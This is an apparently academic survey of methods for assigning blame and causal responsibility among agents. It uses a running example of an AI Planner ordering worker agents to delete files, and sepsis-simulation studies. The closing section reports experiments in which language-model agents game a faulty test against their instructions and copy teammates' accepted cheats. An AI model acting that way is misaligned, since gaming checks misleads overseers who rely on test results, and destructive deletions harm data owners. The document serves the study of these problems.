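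The researchers who proposed these rules acknowledged that it is often important to identify actual causes. Their later work on actual causality bases responsibility on causes in a single run, which gives Worker 2 a score of 0. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) also considers a single run, but uses the Shapley value. It traces each scored part of a final output back through the messages that led to it, finds which sets of agents were enough to support it, and divides the credit among them. Tracing the loss back in the same way leads to the Planner's order and Worker 1's deletion, so each of those agents gets 1/2. But the answer would be the same if Worker 2 had been entirely safe.

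The rules for dividing blame also leave out duties. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at a junction while both are below the speed limit. One ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the accident by acting differently. The other would probably have avoided it by speeding. A method based only on outcomes assigns more blame to the second driver, although the first broke the law. The researchers suggest using such methods alongside judgments about rule-breaking.

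### Experiments in a gridworld and a graph

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity in a gridworld where two agents control one moving figure. Agent 1 steers, sometimes badly because it misjudges the penalty for certain squares. Agent 2 can override a move but incurs a small penalty for doing so. They trained agent 2 on various models of agent 1, some more accurate than others, and calculated agent 2's share of the blame under different rules. A rule that rewards good performance should blame agent 2 least when its model is correct. Marginal contribution and average participation did so, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, did not.

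A second environment covers cases where agents have to coordinate. Four agents move through a graph with an upper and a lower level. At each step they earn 1 if the combined weight of those choosing the lower level reaches a threshold, and lose 1 otherwise. The agents have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the threshold is 1, 7, 9 or 10, which takes at least one, two, three or four agents to reach, respectively. All four always choose the upper level, so they fail at every step. With the shortfall set to 1, these weights give the following totals.

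| Agents needed | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

Marginal contribution assigns the group four times the full blame when any one agent could have fixed the problem alone, and no blame when two had to act together. Average participation always assigns some blame, but the amount shrinks quickly as more agents are needed, which is a serious weakness in large groups. If we count only whether the fish survive, the Shapley value assigns the whole loss to the 100 fishermen, but average participation and the Banzhaf index each assign them less than a trillionth of it, because very few subsets of the group contain the 91 people needed.

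The last tests added errors to the estimated policies in both environments. The Shapley value from a single estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and more so as uncertainty grew. The Blackstone-consistent version never blamed an agent too much, but it assigned less blame in total as uncertainty grew. Among the Blackstone-consistent rules, average participation stayed closest to the shares it would have given with known policies, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the errors were fairly small.

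A rule that assigns little blame to begin with can more easily stay close to the correct shares, and a rule that always gave everyone 0 would be perfectly robust. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that assigning too little blame gives agents less reason to behave well. Both environments are also small and were designed to bring out particular properties, so we can't tell from the results how often the rules would disagree in practice.

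### The cost of computing the shares

The number of subsets doubles with each extra agent, and for each subset we have to find the best policies its members could have followed together. On the four-agent graph, computing the Shapley value took about 2 seconds on a laptop when the policies were known, and the Blackstone-consistent version took about 92 seconds. Mu and Najib proved that their version needs only polynomial memory, but their algorithm goes through every subset, so it can take exponential time.

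Sampling reduces the computation needed to find Shapley values. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) estimated these values by running trained agents in randomly chosen subsets. In a game where three predators chase one prey, the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average. Running 1,000 samples for five agents in a fruit-harvesting game still took about ten hours on a desktop processor.

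Testing each subset of a group of language-model agents may require a new and expensive run. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that removing one agent at a time identified the most important agents as effectively as methods that test many subsets, and was 2.2 to 11.9 times cheaper. But this method measures a form of marginal contribution, so it can miss agents that matter only in combination, such as the two workers. *Causal Agent Replay* describes the same problem for the steps of a run. If a failure requires two bad steps, testing each step alone can make both look fully responsible or both look irrelevant, depending on whether the other step stays bad. The Shapley value assigns half the responsibility to each step.

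To reduce computation, Lu and colleagues also tested having a language model predict how the group would have done without a given agent. On a Minecraft planning task, the predictions disagreed with real runs in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the group failed. More capable models were not consistently more accurate. Jiang and colleagues' tracing method needs no new runs. In a medical question-answering system with three agents, it used 85.7% fewer model calls than calculating the Shapley value from every subset, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.81.

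### The choice of baseline

Every rule here compares what an agent did with something else it might have done, and the choice of this baseline can determine how blame is divided. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the best available policy, which for the Planner means never sending the order. Suppose we instead compare the Planner with a reasonable Planner who, given the same information, would also have sent the order. The Planner then adds nothing to any subset, so its Shapley share is 0 and each worker's is 1/2. If we instead compare the workers with reasonable workers who obey orders, and the Planner with one that sends no order, the Planner's share is 1 and the workers' shares are 0.

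The same problem arises when people use the Shapley value to explain which input features led to a model's prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that different ways of setting up the calculation give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that the criteria for choosing a baseline can be unclear. Young's theorem shows that the axioms allow only one way to divide the scores, but it does not determine where the scores should come from.

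The choice of what replaces an absent agent can change the Shapley values. In the harvesting game, Heuillet and colleagues replaced the absent agent with one that did nothing, one that acted at random, or a copy of another agent's behaviour. The Shapley values differed by an average of 73.1 reward units between the inactive and random replacements, in a game where the whole team earned about 450. Agents acting at random also did damage, such as killing apple trees by stripping them, which made the real agents' contributions harder to measure.

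Lu and colleagues found that the choice of replacement also changed how widely credit was spread among language-model agents. Removing an agent measures how much the group needs someone in that role. In a group with a central coordinator, removal concentrated the credit on a few agents, because the group couldn't work properly without its coordinator. Credit was spread much more evenly in the same group when the researchers kept every role and swapped in a different model, which measures how much the choice of model for a role matters.

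Using the best available policy prevents investigators from choosing a baseline to suit the answer they want, because the rewards and the available policies determine each subset's score. But it holds every agent to a perfect standard, so a Planner that had good reason to think the files were spare copies still receives two-thirds of the blame under the Shapley value.

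## Responsibility as the power to prevent

The rules for dividing blame measure how much better a group could have done while everyone else kept their policies. Another tradition bases responsibility on whether an agent could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, contrasts this approach with the view that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it caused that outcome.

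The tradition draws on the principle, discussed by Harry Frankfurt in 1969, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt argued that the principle has exceptions, such as when Black waits nearby to make sure that Jones kills Smith. Computer scientists have adopted the principle anyway, and they usually take "could have done otherwise" to mean that the agent had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different outcome.

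### Strategies and coalitions

A common model is the *concurrent game structure*. Each agent has a list of available moves in each state, all the agents move at once, and their combined moves determine the next state. If the agents take turns, those who are waiting have only one move, which does nothing. A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's move after any sequence of states.

A group of agents, or *coalition*, $C$ has the power to prevent an outcome $\varphi$ from state $q$ if

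$$\exists f_C\ \forall f_{-C}:\quad \text{run}(q, f_C, f_{-C}) \models \neg\varphi.$$

Here $f_C$ contains a strategy for each member of $C$, and $f_{-C}$ contains one for every other agent. In words, the members of $C$ can choose strategies that avoid the outcome whatever the other agents do.

An agent has *passive responsibility* for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent had the power to prevent it at some point in the run. It has *active responsibility* if its choice made the outcome certain and another choice would have left it avoidable.

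*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates the difference between passive and active responsibility with an example in which two factories pollute a river and the fish die. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are passively responsible. Neither is actively responsible, because neither factory's pollution alone made the deaths certain.

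In the other example, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support clemency. Both refuse at the same time, and the state executes the prisoner, who turns out to be innocent. Each refusal made the execution certain, so both are actively responsible. Neither is passively responsible, because neither could have saved the prisoner without the other.

### Knowing which move to make

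An agent may have a winning strategy without knowing what it is. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use the example of drawing straws. Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob can't tell which is which. If he draws the wrong one, he could have won by drawing the other, but it seems unfair to hold him responsible for not doing so. Naumov and Tao therefore require that the agent know how to avoid the outcome. In simple cases, this means the same move must work in every state the agent can't distinguish from the actual one.

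An agent can know how to prevent a loss without expecting one. Suppose the Planner in the deletion case has good reason to believe that the files are spare copies. Sending no order would still avoid the loss whether or not that belief is right, so the Planner is passively responsible under this test, although its degree of blame is 0.

### Responsibility before and after the event

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, analyze games in which players may not see everything that has happened. Players remember what they have seen and done, and the members of a coalition share their information. Baier and colleagues define three kinds of responsibility:

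- *forward responsibility*: the coalition can guarantee from the start of the game that the outcome won't occur;
- *strategic backward responsibility*: at some point in a particular run, the coalition could have guaranteed this, given what it knew;
- *causal backward responsibility*: the coalition could have avoided the outcome if the other players had kept their strategies and chance events had stayed the same.

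In each case, no smaller coalition may meet the condition.

In the main example, player 1 chooses between two modes. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, player 3 sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses a side. The outcome to avoid is a mismatch. No player can guarantee a match alone, but two pairs can. Players 1 and 3 can do it if player 1 chooses mode B and player 3 copies the coin. Players 2 and 3 can do it by agreeing on a side for mode A and having player 3 copy the coin in mode B.

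Baier and colleagues score a coalition 1 if it contains a responsible coalition and 0 otherwise, then use Shapley values to calculate each player's responsibility. The players' forward responsibilities are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If the game reaches mode B and player 3 chooses the wrong side, player 3 bears all the strategic backward responsibility.

Baier and colleagues proved that a coalition is forward responsible exactly when it contains a strategically backward responsible coalition for every run that ends in the outcome, and no smaller coalition does. Finding the strategically backward responsible coalitions for every such run therefore also shows who had the power to prevent the outcome from the start.

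Causal backward responsibility is equivalent to the but-for test, so Suzy and Billy share it equally. Baier and colleagues defend this result on the grounds that Halpern's definition singles out Suzy by holding fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, which nobody chose. They also argue that if two assassins shoot the same person at the same time, we would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first. But we might blame the slower assassin for attempted murder, so this doesn't show that both caused the death.

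An agent's causal backward responsibility can depend heavily on what the others would have done. Suppose three accident victims need help, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. The first helps and the others don't, so two victims die. If nothing would have persuaded the last three to help, each of them has a responsibility of 1/3 for the failure to save everyone. If the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third has 2/3, and the second and fourth have 1/6 each.

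The Planner is in the same position as that third bystander. In the deletion case, all three kinds of responsibility give the agents the same Shapley shares as dividing the shortfall did, provided that the workers are unable to delete files without an order. If they were merely unwilling, the Planner could not have guaranteed anything by staying silent.

If Worker 2 would have ignored the order, its causal share falls to 0, but its forward and strategic shares stay at 1/6 because it was still able to delete the files. It bears this responsibility although it did nothing wrong and would not have done anything wrong. Assigning it these shares is hard to justify as a judgment about Worker 2, but may help an operator decide whose permissions to restrict.

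### The link between causes and strategies

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the two traditions by turning a structural causal model into a concurrent game. Each variable an agent controls becomes a player, and its possible values become that player's moves. A player whose equation depends on other players' actions moves after them. Each move is an intervention, and the equations determine everything the agents don't control. A player "follows the model" if it always does what its equation prescribes, given the moves so far.

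In one example, a car approaches an obstacle while its driver is distracted. A detection system signals to a driving assistant, which brakes and avoids a collision. The signal is a but-for cause of the car not crashing. In the corresponding game, the detection system has a strategy that leads to a collision if the others follow the model. That strategy is to send no signal, in which case neither the assistant nor the driver brakes.

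Kerkhove and colleagues' general result is that a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome if and only if the group has a strategy that avoids the outcome while everyone else follows the model. The group must also be minimal, which they don't check in their proof. If an irrelevant agent is added to a group that has such a strategy, the larger group still has one, but its actions are not a but-for cause because it is not minimal.

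For Halpern's 2015 definition, we must build the game with the contingency held fixed. For example, Worker 1 can save the files in a game where Worker 2 does nothing. If the contingency consists only of agents' actions, we can instead add those agents to the group, and the two workers can save the files together in the original game. Either way, we must already know the contingency, so the result doesn't help us find causes. Each game also covers only one context.

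This power is weaker than a guarantee because it assumes that everyone else follows the model. Suppose the governor was ready to support clemency and the board refused. The board's refusal was a but-for cause of the execution. The board could have saved the prisoner given what the governor would have done, but it could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

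Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026) distinguish two kinds of passive responsibility in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*. If one prison guard loads a gun and another uses it to kill an inmate, the first guard has *causal* responsibility because loading the gun contributed to the death. If a patient dies in a doctor's absence, the doctor has *strategic* responsibility for failing to prevent the death, but not causal responsibility, because in their account doing nothing is never an actual cause.

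Strategic responsibility requires only that the coalition could have avoided the outcome while the other agents kept their strategies. Causal responsibility requires that every member made a move in the same minimal chain of moves sufficient for the outcome. A coalition that meets both conditions has *combined* responsibility.

They illustrate this with an attempted murder. Two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink, and a waiter serves it. A guard could have intervened but did not. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have.

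| | Causal | Strategic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
| The guard | no | yes | no |

The definition of strategic responsibility doesn't require a minimal coalition, so a coalition of one killer and the waiter would also have combined responsibility, because the killer could have prevented the crime by not adding the poison. Karimian and colleagues say one can restrict the definition to minimal coalitions. They leave open how to divide responsibility within a coalition and how to account for knowledge, intentions and obligations.

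In the deletion case, the tests single out different agents.

| | Planner | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could have guaranteed that the files survived | yes | only with Worker 2 | only with Worker 1 |
| Made the loss certain | no | yes | no |
| Contributed to the loss by acting | yes | yes | no |

Only the Planner has combined responsibility by itself. Like the waiter, Worker 1 took part in the harm, but somebody else would have replaced it. Karimian and colleagues call the waiter an innocent bystander, but Worker 1 would lack combined responsibility by itself even if it had wanted to destroy the files. Active responsibility does identify Worker 1, because the Planner's order left the workers free to refuse and Worker 1's deletion removed the last chance of saving the files.

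### Harms that nobody could prevent alone

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2017) call an outcome a *responsibility void* if it results from several people's actions but none of them is responsible for it. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) give an example with three lakes and three factories. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two neighbouring lakes, and the fish in a lake die if two factories use it. If the factories choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive, so no factory is ever passively responsible for the harm.

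Having agents choose in turn can remove a responsibility void. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of one woman and two men who will be disqualified unless the woman and at least one of the men wear the same colour. If they all choose at once, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible if the team is disqualified. If the woman chooses last, she can guarantee a match, so she alone is responsible. If she chooses first, either man can match her colour, so both men are responsible.

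Sometimes no single agent has the power to prevent an outcome. If the clemency board goes first and refuses, the governor can no longer save the prisoner, and the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival either. Jiang and Naumov (2025) examine *higher-order responsibility*, under which the board can still be held responsible because it could have ensured that someone would be responsible for any execution. If the board had supported clemency, the governor would have had the power to prevent the execution.

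Another remedy is to give one agent control over more of the decisions. If the three factories choose in turn and one company runs the last two, that company can always save the fish. Putting the first two under one company doesn't remove the void.

Naumov and Tao studied yes-or-no decisions in which everyone sees all earlier moves. They proved that every possible outcome has at least one agent responsible for it if and only if every possible sequence of moves includes a point at which one agent could have guaranteed either answer. They call this an *elected dictatorship*. For example, a dean who can decide alone or pass the question to a committee is responsible for whatever the committee decides, while its members, who vote by secret ballot, are not. The theorem does not hold if there is a third possible answer.

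These voids arise because the test requires a single agent who could have guaranteed a different result. Baier and colleagues also count coalitions, so in their account someone always has a positive share of responsibility for a harm that the whole group could have prevented. Holding the other agents' actions fixed also removes some voids. Suppose the factories choose at the same time, the first and third use lake A, and the second uses lake B. The third could have saved the fish by using lake C, so it is a but-for cause of their deaths.

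Responsibility is harder to assign when a vote is unanimous. If three people all vote to kill a cat, none of them could have saved it by voting differently, and no single vote made its death certain. Mohsen and Naumov describe a *best-effort* test under which all three are responsible, because voting to spare the cat could only have helped. But this test applies only when everyone acts once and at the same time.

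Voters may also disown a result they produced together. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses a vote on a pay cut in which the decision depends on several criteria. Suppose each of three voters thinks a different one of three criteria is not met. Every criterion passes by two votes to one, so the pay cut goes ahead although all three voters oppose it. We could hold different voters responsible for different criteria, which is an example of what Braham and van Hees call *fragmented* responsibility. They proved that, for a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can avoid responsibility voids only if it allows fragmentation.

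Chance also creates voids. In Mu and Najib's icy junction example, the two cars still have a 0.12 chance of crashing if both brake. Even together they can't guarantee safety, so neither would be responsible under a test based on guarantees. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, developed a logic that combines probability with knowledge and strategic power to cover such cases.

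### Harms that several agents could prevent

*Diffusion of responsibility* occurs when two or more agents could each have prevented a harm. Jiang and Naumov consider it undesirable because each agent can blame the others or wait for them to act. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) proved that two agents can avoid diffusion only if one of them makes the decision alone.

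Mohsen and Naumov treat the same property as a safeguard. They say a system has *k-oversight* if at least $k$ agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With two-oversight, one faulty or malicious agent can't cause harm unless another agent also fails to use its power to prevent it. They prove that if some distribution of control over a system's decisions achieves k-oversight, a distribution among just $k$ agents does too, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one.

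The deletion case has one-oversight, because the Planner is the only agent that could have prevented the loss on its own. If a single agent controlled both workers, that agent could also have prevented it, and the system would have two-oversight. But the files would be no safer if the new agent obeyed every order.

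## How an action's effect passes through other agents

An AI system recommends treatment C for a patient with sepsis, the clinician accepts it, and the patient dies. Suppose the patient would have lived if the system had recommended treatment E. E may be the better treatment, or it may be useless and the patient would have lived only because the clinician would have overridden the recommendation and chosen something else. As Triantafyllou and colleagues point out, the overall difference in outcome is the same in both cases, so it can mislead anyone judging the AI system.

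That overall difference is the *total counterfactual effect*. Let $Y$ be 1 if the patient lives and 0 otherwise. If $\tau$ is the actual run and $a$ is an alternative action, the total counterfactual effect of $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau] - Y(\tau).$$

Here $Y_a$ is the outcome if we set the action to $a$ and let everything after it respond. We average over the chance events that are consistent with the run.

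### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) gives the standard way to separate the direct and indirect routes. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which changes how well the drug works. To find the drug's direct effect, we have to hold aspirin intake fixed in one of two ways. The *controlled direct effect* holds it at a level we choose. The *natural direct effect* holds it at the level each patient would have taken without the drug. If a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not.

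To find the indirect effect, Pearl withholds the drug but gives the patient as much aspirin as the patient would have taken with the drug. We can't find this effect by holding a variable fixed, because the direct route has no variable between the drug and the recovery.

The same idea applies when the intermediary is an agent. A firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's natural direct effect, which excludes the competitor's reaction. If the firm is considering a bluff, it needs to know the natural indirect effect, which is the effect of the competitor reacting to a decision the firm hasn't made.

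In the deletion case, let $Y$ now be 1 if the files survive. A refusal by Worker 1 has a total effect of 0 on $Y$, because Worker 2 then deletes the files. If we hold Worker 2 at its actual inaction, the refusal has an effect of 1, which is its natural direct effect. The Halpern–Pearl definition uses the same contingency to count Worker 1's deletion as a cause. If we instead fix Worker 2 at "deletes", the controlled direct effect is 0.

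### When agents keep responding to one another

A *path-specific effect* extends this method to any set of routes through a causal model. We choose some of the arrows and let the change travel only along those. The other arrows carry the values they would have carried without the change.

With a single round of treatment, we can isolate the effect that passes through the clinician. We let the clinician see recommendation E and respond to it, but if they don't override it, the patient still gets C. Any difference in the outcome must then have come through the clinician.

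A path-specific effect can give the wrong answer when there are several rounds. Suppose the clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over only when the patient is critical. Treatment E would have made the patient critical, and the clinician would have stepped in the next day with a treatment that worked. A path-specific effect that blocks E from reaching the patient is 0, because the patient never becomes critical and the clinician never steps in. If we unblock that route, a clinician who accepts every recommendation can wrongly get a positive effect simply because E was better for the patient than C.

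Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore defined the *agent-specific effect*, which compares three worlds:

1. The AI system recommends E, and everyone responds.
2. The AI system recommends C, as it did in the actual run.
3. The AI system recommends C, but the chosen agents take the actions they took in world 1. All other agents take their actual later actions, and the patient's condition responds to this mixture.

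The agent-specific effect is the outcome in world 3 minus the outcome in world 2. For a chosen set of agents $N$,

$$\text{ASE}^N_a = \mathbb{E}[Y_{I} \mid \tau] - Y(\tau),$$

where $I$ fixes every later action of the agents in $N$ at its value in world 1 and every other later action at its actual value.

The clinician who takes over in a crisis now gets the right score. This clinician takes over in world 1, so in world 3 the patient receives C followed by the clinician's treatment. If that treatment also works after C, the clinician-specific effect is 1. The clinician who accepts everything acts the same way in worlds 1 and 2, so world 3 is identical to the actual run and the effect is 0.

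A path-specific effect can't reproduce this result because it uses only two worlds. In world 1, the clinician has to respond to everything that follows from E, including the AI system's later recommendations, but we measure the result using the AI system's actual recommendations.

Events could not have gone as they do in World 3, where the clinician treats a crisis the patient may not be having, much as the bluffed competitor reacts to a decision nobody made. No experiment can produce this world for a given run, so estimates of it depend on assumptions about chance, such as noise monotonicity.

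### How much of the AI system's effect came through the clinician

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure in a sepsis simulator. In each round, the AI system recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital sooner. The researchers trained the AI system on a model that overstated the benefit of antibiotics and understated that of vasopressors, so that the clinician would have reason to disagree with it. A trust parameter between 0 and 1 controlled how often the clinician accepted the recommendations.

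The researchers generated 100 failed runs at each level of trust and tried every alternative action by either agent. They kept the 9,197 alternatives that would have given the patient at least a 0.8 chance of success. At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of these alternatives for the AI system had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, we could leave every recommendation as it was, switch only the clinician's decisions to the ones they would have made under the alternative, and still get most of the improvement.

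The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached 0 at full trust. The zero follows from the definition, since a clinician who never overrides anything can't pass on an effect. But the path-specific effect, calculated for comparison, remained positive even at full trust.

The 40% figure describes a simulated clinician who is equally likely to override advice in every state, whereas real doctors are more selective. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave imperfect advice to 228 US critical care physicians. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. With a less prescriptive form of advice, the figure was 42.9%, so a recommendation's effect can depend on its form as well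 as on the treatment it proposes. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a physical simulation of the same kind of decision, in which physicians changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI system's suggestion. Both experiments confirm that advice changes what clinicians do, but neither measured how much that change affected patients' outcomes.

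### Splitting the total effect

An action can affect the outcome through what agents do later and through the state of the world. In later work on decomposition (2025), Triantafyllou and colleagues define two quantities that seem to match these routes. The *total agent-specific effect* is the agent-specific effect when the chosen set includes every agent. It measures the effect of keeping the action itself unchanged while giving all later actions the values they would have had if that action had changed. The *state-specific effect* is the effect of changing the action while holding all later actions at their actual values.

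We might expect these two quantities to add up to the total effect, but in general they don't. To find a split that does add up, let $Y_0$ be the actual outcome and $Y_1$ the outcome after the change. Let $M$ be the outcome in the mixed world where the action is unchanged but everyone later acts as they would have after the change. Adding and subtracting $M$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1] - Y_0 = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[M] - Y_0)}_{\text{total agent-specific effect}} - \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[M] - \mathbb{E}[Y_1])}_{\text{reverse state-specific effect}}.$$

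The second term is a state-specific effect in reverse. It is the effect of restoring the original action in the world after the change, while holding everyone's later actions fixed as they are in that world. Subtracting it gives the part of the total effect that passes through the state.

The results for the deletion case are as follows.

| Effect on the survival of the files | The Planner sends no order | Worker 1 refuses |
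|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1 | 0 |
| Total agent-specific effect | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse state-specific effect | 0 | 0 |
| State-specific effect | 0 | 1 |

The Planner's order affects the files only through the workers. If we send the order but have the workers behave as if it had never arrived, the files survive. The files are lost if we withhold the order but have the workers behave as they actually did.

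The simple sum fails for Worker 1's refusal, because $0 + 1$ is not 0. The new formula has a weakness here too. It gives $0 - 0$, as if the refusal did nothing by any route. In the mixed world, Worker 1 deletes the files and Worker 2 tries to delete them too, so nothing is saved. We can also go from the actual run to the alternative through the other mixed world, in which Worker 1 refuses and Worker 2 still does nothing. The split is then $+1$ for the refusal itself and $-1$ for Worker 2's response, which describes the case much better. Both splits are arithmetically correct, so the theorem doesn't determine which one an investigator should use.

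### Dividing the two parts

When several agents pass on the total agent-specific effect, Triantafyllou and colleagues divide it among them with the Shapley value. They use the same formula as for dividing blame but score each subset of agents by its agent-specific effect. The axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value also apply here.

When the Planner sends no order, the effect through Worker 1 alone is 1. The effect through Worker 2 alone is 0, since Worker 2 deletes nothing with or without the order. The effect through both is 1, so Worker 1 gets all of it. The Shapley shares of blame were the same for both workers because each subset's score depended on what its members could have prevented. Here the scores depend on which actions would have changed without the order, and only Worker 1's action would have changed.

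For the part that passes through the state, the researchers use *intrinsic causal contributions*, which measure how much we learn from the chance events at each step. Let $V$ be the variance of $M - Y_1$ over the contexts that fit the run. Let $V_k$ be the variance that remains, on average, once we also know the chance events up to and including step $k$. Step $k$ then receives

$$\psi_k = \frac{V_{k-1} - V_k}{V} \times \text{reverse state-specific effect}.$$

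If $V$ is above 0, the scores of the steps after the action add up to the whole reverse state-specific effect. If nothing is random, $V$ is 0 and the method can't divide the effect. A step whose result was never in doubt scores 0, even if it is essential to the route. The scores therefore show where an investigator most needs to find out what would have happened, which may not be where the damage occurred.

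In the case where an override at step 10 had an estimated 82% chance of success, the clinician had accepted a recommendation of antibiotics and ventilation. Giving antibiotics and vasopressors instead had a total effect of 0.82. Of this, 0.374 (45.6%) came through the later decisions of the AI system and the clinician, and 0.446 (54.4%) came through the patient's condition. Nearly all the uncertainty about the second part concerned the patient's condition at step 13.

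Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using this split to refine judgments of blame. A clinician should be able to predict how a treatment will affect a patient, but perhaps not how a new version of an AI system will respond to the treatment. The AI system's later responses account for 26.5% of the action's effect, so if we don't hold the clinician responsible for them, the clinician's share of the blame for the action falls from 100% to 73.5%. The clinician's own later decisions account for 19.1% of the effect.

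This works only if all the parts have the same sign. When one agent's response would have undone an action's benefit, as Worker 2's would have, the parts aren't fractions of a whole. The reduction also depends on the clinician's beliefs, which the split doesn't measure. A clinician who had worked with the system for years might well have foreseen its responses.

A second run of the sepsis experiment supports using the Shapley value. From 600 failed runs, the researchers selected 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. The clinician-specific and AI-specific effects, measured separately, did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%. The Shapley shares always add up and followed the same pattern as before, with the clinician's share falling to 0 at full trust.

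### A language model that gives the orders

In the same work, a Llama 2 language model called the Planner instructed two actors in a grid world. The actors were small neural networks trained to carry out instructions such as "pick up the pink object". Each actor collected an object from a box and delivered it to the location of the same colour. Pink objects were worth more than green ones. Some squares carried random penalties, which were much smaller for an actor whose object matched the square's colour.

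In the actual run, both actors picked up pink objects and delivered them, for a total reward of 183.2. The researchers then made the second actor disobey and pick up a green object. The Planner responded by sending that actor to the green location, and in one sampled alternative the total reward was 199.0.

The total effect again differed from the sum of the total agent-specific and state-specific effects. To calculate the total agent-specific effect, the researchers sent the second actor along the green route with the pink object, so it incurred the heavier penalties for mismatched colours. To calculate the state-specific effect, they sent it along the pink route with the green object, which was also a mismatch. Each calculation therefore included a penalty that neither real route would have incurred.

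The total agent-specific effect was attributed entirely to the second actor. The first actor's share was zero because it behaved the same way in both worlds. The Planner's share was also zero, although it had changed its instruction, because instructions don't move objects or actors.

The researchers then changed the Planner's instruction from pink to green without intervening on the actor. The total effect was the same, but all of it now passed through later actions and was attributed to the second actor. So the effect of one change of plan can be decomposed in two ways, depending on whether we start from the instruction or from the action that carries it out.

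Agent-specific effects are therefore a poor guide to the role of intermediaries. Suppose a client had asked the Planner in the deletion case for the deletion, and the Planner would not have ordered it otherwise. The total effect of the client's request is then attributed entirely to Worker 1. The Planner's share is 0, because changing its order while Worker 1 still deletes the files saves none of them. Yet the request would never have reached Worker 1 without the Planner. The measure copies each chosen agent's actions from the alternative world regardless of who prompted them, so it assigns the effect to the agents that act on the environment directly. To assess the Planner's role, an investigator has to test the Planner's own action.

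Influence on other agents is another separate quantity. *MAGIC* (2026), a training method for groups of agents, replaces one agent's action and measures how much its teammates' predicted futures change. By that kind of measure, a refusal by Worker 1 has a strong effect because Worker 2 then deletes the files instead of doing nothing, even though the refusal's total effect on the loss is 0.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

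Experiments on language-model agents have begun to measure how strongly one agent's conduct can change another's. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) distinguishes messages sent by agents assigned to persuade from those passed on by other agents. On one model, hearing a persuader's views from peers was associated with about as much change in belief as hearing them from the persuader. Agents that were already changing their minds could account for some of these associations.

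*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 controlled, preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test. In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check often labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

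When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
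| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

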